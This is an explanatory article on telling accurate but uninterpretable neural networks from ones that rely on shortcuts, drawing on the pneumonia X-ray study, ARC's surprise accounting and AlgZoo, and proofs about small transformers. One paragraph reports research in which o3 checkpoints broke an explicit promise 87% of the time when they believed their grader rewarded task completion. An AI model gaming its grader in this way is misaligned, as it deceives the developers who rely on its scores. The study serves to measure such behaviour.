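# Telling correct but incomprehensible models from spurious ones

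## Three reasons a model nobody understands can score well

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, often predict well in ways nobody can describe. Such a network may have found real regularities that are too numerous or too faint for a person to follow, or it may depend on an accidental pattern in its data and fail when the data change. Telling these cases apart without an explanation of the network is an unsolved problem in machine learning, related to older problems in statistics and the philosophy of science.

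A network turns an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia, through a long series of simple calculations. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which differ for each input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. *Training* sets the weights by running the network on an example with a known answer, measuring the error, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this over many examples. A *feature* is a property of the input that the output may depend on, such as a white patch low in the left lung.

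### The pneumonia classifier

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both hospitals and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

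The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, which is odd because both are lower than the 0.931 for the two combined.

The reason is that 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH. If we pair an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both drawn at random from the pooled test set, then nearly three quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly, whatever the lungs look like. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, without using the image, and it scored 0.861.

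A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to its answer highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The network did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. These heatmaps are the source of the often-repeated claim that the pneumonia classifier worked by spotting the token, but they came from the hospital network, not the pneumonia classifier.

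An experiment with artificial pneumonia rates gives better evidence that the pneumonia networks used which hospital a patient came from. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

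The original network had probably learned something about lungs as well. It scored well above 0.5 within each hospital, and in Indiana it did at least as well as the networks trained on a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756), though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margins of error are wide. Some of its success within hospitals may come from smaller cues of the same sort. Another network correctly identified whether each Mount Sinai X-ray tested came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

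Suppose a second classifier also scores 0.931 on the same pooled test but does not use information about which hospital an X-ray came from. It combines several hundred slight signs of disease, such as small changes in the texture of the lung or the sharpness of an edge. Each sign is nearly uninformative by itself, and radiologists know of none of them. Suppose nobody can explain either network. Despite their equal scores, the first is likely to do much worse at the next hospital and the second is not. Here, scoring each hospital separately would expose the difference, but only because somebody recorded where each X-ray came from and thought to check.

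### Noise fitting, shortcuts and genuine structure

A good score can have three sources. *Noise fitting* is matching accidents of the training examples. For example, a network might get one training X-ray right because of a scratch that appears on no other. The scratch doesn't help with new X-rays, so performance drops even on those from the same hospital. A *shortcut* is a pattern that does predict the answer in the data collected but stops doing so when conditions change, such as the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia. *Genuine structure* is a pattern that keeps predicting the answer under the changes in conditions that matter for the model's intended use. A *spurious model* is one whose good score comes from noise fitting or shortcuts. A model can draw on more than one source at once, as the pneumonia network does.

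The usual check is a *held-out test*, on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source. Zech and colleagues held out 20% of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai, and the 0.931 is a held-out score. The test exposes models that fit noise, because scratches and other accidents do not recur in the fresh examples. The hospital and the second classifier's faint signs of disease would both recur, so a model relying on either could still score well.

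Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, generalize this by sorting decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on held-out data of the same kind but fail on data that differ systematically. The intended solution works on all three. To demonstrate this, they trained a small standard network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate these pictures, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had relied on position. Testing it on any number of pictures with the original layout could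 not have revealed this.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as the difference between the pneumonia network's training X-rays and those from Indiana. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) measured several shifts in two disused mines, where networks had to work out a walker's position from the magnetic field recorded by a phone. A random held-out split overstated performance by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with tests on a new phone, and by 0.41 compared with tests on a new person. Part of the excess arose because overlapping stretches of the same recording fell on both sides of the split. A held-out test catches noise fitting only if the held-out examples are separate from the training examples.

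The networks had still learned something durable. Platte and colleagues retested the unchanged networks in one mine after 34 months, with a phone model that did not exist during training and a surveyor who was not in the training data. In 95% of the repeated training runs, precision was at least 0.39, more than sixteen times chance.

Larger models still have the hospital problem. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks trained on microscope images of tissue. For each image, they took the 50 others that a network represented most similarly, and divided the number showing the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one network had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from another network's activations with 99.3% accuracy.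 The classification errors suggest that this information is used, not just present, because the images of the wrong cancer type that misled the classification came disproportionately from the same centre as the image being classified. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises a later test of 20 such networks, which found none fully robust, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten to reduce their dependence on the centre.

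### Which changes of condition matter

*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) defines a *false structure*, which is closely related to a shortcut. A rule is a false structure relative to a subset of the images of interest if it uses different properties from the correct rule, gives the same answer on every image in the subset, and gives a different answer on at least one of the other images. In the paper's example, every fire truck in a set of photographs comes with a small blue line and no other picture has one, so "contains a blue line" agrees with "contains a fire truck" on every photograph in the set.

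Thesing and colleagues also trained a network on 60 small grey images, each with a light stripe on a dark ground, to tell horizontal stripes from vertical. The images with vertical stripes were brighter throughout by an amount too small to see. The network classified all of 1,000 new images correctly. It misclassified all of another 1,000 that looked the same but had the brightness difference reversed. Adding up the pixel values and comparing the total with 96 would produce exactly these results. Yet when the researchers made the brightness difference smaller, the network's answers departed slightly from that rule, so even here they could not state precisely what it had learned.

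The harm a false structure does depends, as they note, on the probability of meeting an image where g and f disagree. That probability depends on where the model is used as much as on the model itself. If a clinic only had to rank a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai patients, and the pneumonia rates stayed the same, the hospital would be a sound predictor, but it is a shortcut when the model is used on patients from Indiana.

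A cue may also hold up at every hospital and still be of little clinical use, as Zech and colleagues point out. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear on X-rays that show one, and a network may learn to detect the tube. In an emergency department, the patients who most need the diagnosis have no tube yet. Testing at ten more hospitals would not reveal the problem if all the X-rays came from patients already under treatment.

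Researchers do not agree on what makes a pattern spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed publications on the subject and found four standards, sometimes several in one publication. The most common was whether the pattern generalises (44% of publications), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it is harmful (28%) and whether a human would use the same pattern (18%). The last standard would make the second pneumonia classifier spurious by definition, since no radiologist uses its signs. It would rule out a model that is both correct and incomprehensible without any test, whereas the generalisation standard leaves that question to evidence. Even Thesing and colleagues, who call structures "false" when they differ from what people recognise, allow that some of them may hold useful information people miss.

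### Whether people understand a model, and whether it is right

A *compact explanation* is an account of why a model behaves as it does that is much shorter than the model or a list of its cases. For example, "It ranks Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients" explains much of the pooled score of 0.931. A printout of the network's 6,963,081 parameters would be complete but wouldn't explain the score. A heatmap is short enough, but it may not be an explanation either. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that diagnose disease from medical images, warns in its discussion of eye photographs that a network can depend on the wrong feature within the correct region.

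Some explanations can be scored by how much surprise they remove, and the unit for this is the *bit*. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. About 10% of the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays have a pneumonia label, which makes each such label worth about 3.3 bits. For someone who knows that the X-ray came from Mount Sinai it is worth about 1.5. The hospital's name has removed more than half the surprise, although it is no evidence about the lungs beyond the local rate of disease. (Description length measures whole models in the same unit.)

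Whether anyone understands a model is a separate question from whether it is right. The hospital rule is easy to understand but fails in Indiana, while the second classifier is, by supposition, right even though nobody can follow it. People often confuse the two questions because understanding a model is one good way to find its mistakes. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to learn that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, which a network could exploit from the start. But our failure to understand a model is not itself a mistake in the model, and when we can't understand it, we need other evidence that it is right.

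### AI systems used beyond their tests

General-purpose AI systems meet far more varied conditions than an X-ray classifier does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to an output, and that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should therefore ask for evidence connecting the test setting to the setting where the system is used.

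Testing on real traffic helps with this, within limits. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues conversations sampled from past use. The estimates hold for conversations like those sampled, but new tools or uses can change the mix of conversations. The simulation can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing it.

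A model can also score well by doing whatever its test rewards. Developers train language models partly by having an automated *grader* score their outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit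 promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

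## What a failed search for an explanation shows

Suppose researchers study the second pneumonia classifier for a year and find no compact explanation of how it works. There may be none, or they may have missed it. Producing an explanation would settle the question, but proving that none exists is usually impossible.

### Why nobody can rule out a short description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because a program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list. The weights of a trained network are a string of bits, so they have a Kolmogorov complexity too.

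Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the length of any program that prints a particular string is an upper limit on the string's complexity, but no general method can certify that the program is the shortest.

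The obvious way to find the shortest program that prints a string is to run every program up to about the string's length and keep the shortest one that works. The obstacle, described in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), is that some programs never stop, and no procedure can identify all of them. While a short program is still running, nobody knows whether it will eventually print the string. A searcher can run many programs side by side and keep the shortest one that has succeeded so far, but cannot know when it is the shortest possible.

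Proof does not solve this problem. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) measures the difficulty of proving theorems by the number of bits of axioms they require. By Chaitin's theorem, for each consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof), there is some number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L. Yet only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less (nLab), so infinitely many strings have a complexity greater than L that the system cannot prove.

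Chaitin remarks that the proof resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number not nameable in under twenty words", a phrase that names the number in nine. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above one million bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes this about any string, and prints that string. The program needs only the axioms, the rules and the number one million, which might take ten thousand bits. This ten-thousand-bit program would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, so a system that proves only true statements cannot contain such a proof.

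These results apply only loosely to explanations of networks. Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run, but an explanation has to be usable. Researchers could in principle test every explanation of up to 1,000 bits that a computer can check within a second, and so prove that none works. In practice they would never finish, because there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates.

A short program may reproduce a network without explaining it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks. It gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games without training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed would regenerate AlphaZero's weights, but someone who read it would not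 learn why AlphaZero chooses one move over another.

The same overview describes a case in which an explanation exists but every practical search for it fails. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code except which outputs go with which inputs. If someone scrambled a simple, correct algorithm in this way and stored the result as a network, the network would be sound and have a short explanation that nobody would find. This is an extreme case, because ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything.

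### Surprise accounting

Since nobody can certify that an explanation is the shortest, it would help to know when to stop looking. ARC's researchers have proposed *surprise accounting*, which scores an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures the coincidences it describes. Stating that a certain gate is of one kind when it could equally have been of another adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation is what remains surprising to someone who accepts it. A long list of cases leaves nothing unexplained, but the list itself has a very high surprise. A vague remark adds little surprise and leaves nearly everything unexplained.

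ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top half of the circuit combines the eight inputs into one value using seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates at some of the connections. The bottom half does the same with a different arrangement of gates, and a last gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every input anyone tries.

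There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be TRUE as FALSE, so each carries 1 bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits.

Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. For 256 inputs this is about 106.25 bits, which brings the total down to about 107.25.

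The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one connection has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, including the two connections into the last gate, either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. Given the pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs, and by a rough calculation each layer of gates halves it, because nobody has yet noticed any pattern in which gates are AND and which are OR. By the last gate it is −0.125. That raises the chance of a TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and leaves 91.17 bits. The explanation now takes 16 bits, so the total is about 107.17.

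Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven pairs, so this adds 7 bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, and the last gate is an OR, so the output is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

| Explanation so far | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
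|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern too | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates in the third row took 15 bits to specify and saved 15.08, so someone judging each step by its immediate benefit might well have dropped it, even though it was most of the answer. A search can therefore stall one step short of a complete explanation with almost no sign that it is close.

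### When to stop looking

The way the designer made the circuit suggests that it has no explanation in fewer than 23 bits. He chose the top half at random, copied it in reversed form to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the choice of OR at the end, and the match between the last gate's two connections. Those are 23 yes-or-no choices, so the explanation contains as much coincidence as the designer put in.

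The same comparison works for a trained network. If only one in 2ᵏ random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained one, then training has done k bits of selection, or *optimisation*. An explanation whose total surprise is about k bits accounts for all of that selection, and there is no reason to expect a better one. If the total is far above k, the explanation is still missing some reason for the good performance. But k is hard to measure for a real network. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but it may be far too high.

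This rule allows for networks that have no compact explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the capitals of the world's countries. "Ulaanbaatar" can't be derived from "Mongolia", so a lookup table, a list of questions and answers, may have as low a total as any explanation can, and would then be a sufficient explanation. If a network multiplies two-digit numbers by a general method, a table would be a poor explanation, because a description of the method would be much shorter than a list of thousands of products.

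A network that had memorised capital cities could be explained only by a lookup table. One that had memorised the mistaken labels in its training set would need a table of the same length, even though the entries were false. So even if someone could prove that a network had no compact explanation, the proof would not show whether the network was right.

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, a collection ARC released in January 2026, applies surprise accounting to trained networks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. A programmer can solve this in a few lines by going through the sequence once and tracking the two largest numbers so far and their positions.

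The networks also read one number at a time. Each has a small set of units, or *neurons*, whose activations are its memory. At every step, the network computes new activations from the old ones and the latest number, and replaces any negative result with zero. After the last number, it converts the activations into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer. ARC tests the networks on random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.

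An account counts as an explanation here only if it yields a *mechanistic estimate*, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from running it on samples. "There are ten positions, so it is right 10% of the time" is a mechanistic estimate, though a useless one. ARC uses the term "full understanding" for when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

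The smallest network in the case study has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and says which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation starts from the difference between the network's two scores, whose sign determines the answer. The plane of possible input pairs divides into six wedges that meet at zero, and within each wedge the difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is in effect comparing x₀ with x₁ directly and can go wrong only when they are almost equal. The fraction of inputs that close together gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

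Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, checking which coefficient is larger in four wedges takes 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The researchers could then write down a network of the same size that is always right, with every weight either +1 or −1.

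The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. A version built by hand is right 99.99% of the time. Checking every region separately would take too much computation even at this size, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many regions at once. Its estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one.

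**432 parameters.** With sixteen neurons and ten numbers to read, the third network is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC has not explained it despite substantial effort. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a region-by-region account would contain far more bits than the weights themselves. The researchers looked for recognisable features instead, and found five:

- Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest.
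- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number.
- Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but with the second most recent number left out of the maximum.
- Neuron 1 does this with the third most recent number left out.

Computing the maximum with each number left out in turn is useful for this task. In the sequence 3, 7, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 does not change the maximum, but leaving out the 7 changes it to 5, the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima, and it was right 99% of the time. It needed 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16.

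Most of the remaining eleven neurons are densely connected to the others and do not separate into small groups. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons with those in its handmade network. The five descriptions are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors build up over ten steps. As a result, the features do not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy or explain why it is 95.3% rather than, say, 80%. ARC would consider an estimate as efficient as random sampling a major breakthrough, and considers a full understanding even harder to reach.

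ARC invited others to try, and Martin Keane found that the network is right every time if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so it makes mistakes because the other eight numbers interfere. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy. The activations also follow a kind of spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle of the spiral into a position, with a small correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Keane said the description was lengthy and needed a more compact form. Much of it relies on watching the network run, whereas ARC wants the same facts deduced from the weights. ARC has since published methods for other estimation problems, including networks with random weights, but has announced no explanation of this network.

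### How much opacity counts against a model

The 432-parameter network is hard to understand even though its task has a short, well-known solution, so the task's complexity can't explain the difficulty. Training adjusted the weights to reduce errors and never favoured weights that a person could read. A network can therefore find a good solution to a simple problem and still have no known short explanation.

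Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that networks that performed equally well could differ greatly inside. A researcher therefore cannot infer from the task what to look for. The network may not even have learned the rule behind its training labels. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, investigators worked out the mechanism of a small network and concluded that it had never learned the rule its trainer used to label the data, and that recovering that rule from the network would be intractable.

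The 432-parameter network gets 95.3% of fresh random sequences right, so it is not fitting noise either. Its accuracy also provably stays the same when all ten inputs are multiplied by the same positive number. The network adds no constants to its sums, so this scaling multiplies every activation and every score by that number, and the highest score stays highest. The network therefore gives the same answers when inputs near one are scaled up to the millions. Adding the same amount to all ten inputs also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but nothing in the design guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same.

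Some of the tangle in the trained networks may cause mistakes, since for all three sizes the network that people built and understood was more accurate than the one that training produced. The larger handmade network did, however, have the advantage of six extra neurons. And a trained network that picks the right answer out of ten 95.3% of the time is mostly doing something correct, though most of how it does so remains unexplained.

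A failed search for an explanation counts against a model only if such searches fail more often for spurious models than for sound ones. Suppose they fail for 95% of spurious networks and 90% of sound ones. If the probability that a network is spurious starts at 50%, a failed search raises it to only 51%. A failed search could also lower the probability, because many known shortcuts are simple, such as the hospital in the pneumonia study or the position of the stars and moons. If searches failed for 60% of spurious networks and 90% of sound ones, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to 40%. These rates are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but AlgZoo is a reason to think that the failure rate for sound networks is high.

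### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Many researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out the algorithms inside networks, expect more of explanation than this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states the expectation as a conjecture. It starts from the idea that a network works on new data to the extent that it has learned regularities, and that things are compressible because of their regularities. A good explanation should bring out the regularities the network has learned.

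Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a danger in *alien concepts*, which a network depends on but nobody can translate into terms people understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that such concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, if that intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave the definition of the complexity class to later work. But they argue that their field depends on the principle, because it is unclear how researchers could proceed if most of what a network uses is beyond human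 understanding.

If the strong principle were true, a network that worked for good reasons would have an understandable explanation. Failing to find one after a thorough enough search would make it more likely that the network is a collection of accidents and shortcuts. But the principle sets no limit on the time or tools a search might need, so it gives no way to judge whether a search was thorough enough.

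AlgZoo does not refute the principle, because a network that finds the second-largest number hardly counts as an intelligence, and someone may still explain it. The features found so far are simple and familiar. Each one is a maximum or a difference between ordinary numbers. The network is hard to explain because of how sixteen such quantities interact over ten steps. If the same is true of larger networks, people could understand every concept a network uses and still be unable to say why it works.

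How close the search came to succeeding also depends on what counts as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" of a network's behaviour might mean most of the variance in it. By that measure, the 432-parameter network may be close to being understood. Keane found that when the largest number comes before the second largest, three directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the output scores for any given pair of positions. But the network errs on only 4.7% of sequences, so the small remaining variance could contain whatever causes those errors. ARC's standard is stricter because it requires an explanation to predict how often the network fails.

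In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, an idea related to what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. He thinks so because mathematicians and physicists have eventually made sense of nearly every surprising result they have met. He gives less than even odds to a separate claim, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. For a network, this would mean that finding an explanation is not much harder than training it.

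A failed search would be informative only if the second claim were true. If some method could explain most networks of a few hundred parameters using about as much compute as it took to train them, a network of that size that it failed to explain would be unusual, and we would have good reason to suspect it. At present, hardly any network of that size has a full explanation, so the 432-parameter network is not unusual in lacking one.

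## Explanations that machines can use and people cannot read

An explanation that nobody can read may still be useful if a program can calculate something from it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations of this kind for neural networks. Each would be a text in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard for a person to follow. An algorithm would use the text to estimate some fact about the network, such as how often it makes a dangerous mistake. These explanations would not be compact, so failing to find a compact one is little evidence against them.

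### Proofs about a small transformer

A mathematical proof is an explanation that a computer can check even when it is too long for anyone to read. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate 151 small *transformers* were. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They rely on *attention*, a set of proportions that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the result. Gross and colleagues trained each network from a different random starting point to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

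All the networks worked in much the same way. They gave larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and output a copy of the number with the most attention. Given 7, 20, 40 and 41, for example, a network gives 41 about 3.4 times as much attention as 40, and almost none to 7 or 20.

Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy by combining a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Shorter proofs use knowledge of the mechanism to skip most of that work, but the minimum accuracy they guarantee is lower.

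| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the attention and copying steps separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantees fall because the description of the mechanism leaves out many small effects with no apparent pattern. For example, a number's place in the list slightly affects how much attention it gets. When Gross and colleagues removed this effect, average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof that leaves the effect out has to assume it does as much damage as it could, and these assumed losses add up across the network. Two of the crudest proofs guaranteed accuracy of only about 0.0003%.

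Suppose a hundred small errors are each +1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 100. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 10. A proof has to assume the worst case of 100 unless it also shows that the signs are unrelated. Larger networks have more parts where such errors can build up, and Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to short proofs.

### Assuming no structure until someone points it out

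Since 2022 ARC has been developing an alternative that would use the 10. An *estimator*, the algorithm that produces the estimate, starts by treating the quantities inside a network as unrelated. An explanation can show that some of them are related, which changes the estimate. ARC calls this reasoning *heuristic* because it gives a best guess, not a guarantee.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Finding that rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them would give far too low an estimate if the conditions tended to occur together. ARC accepts this risk because it expects any such tendency to have a cause that an explanation could describe.

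The same approach limits what we can conclude from tests. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it would count the 100 outputs already checked but keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, since the explanation gives no structural reason to change it. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator with that explanation could give the right answer.

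ARC also applies this rule to the parts of a network, so a correlation between two neurons on sampled inputs doesn't count as an explanation. The rule is strict because training may produce a network that behaves well on the inputs people test and badly on others.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

This approach works only if surprising behaviour has a reason that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a restricted form of this idea into a precise conjecture.

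The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the output always determines the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an *advice string* π and satisfies two conditions:

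- For every C that has property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with P, some advice of manageable length leads V to accept the circuit as having P.

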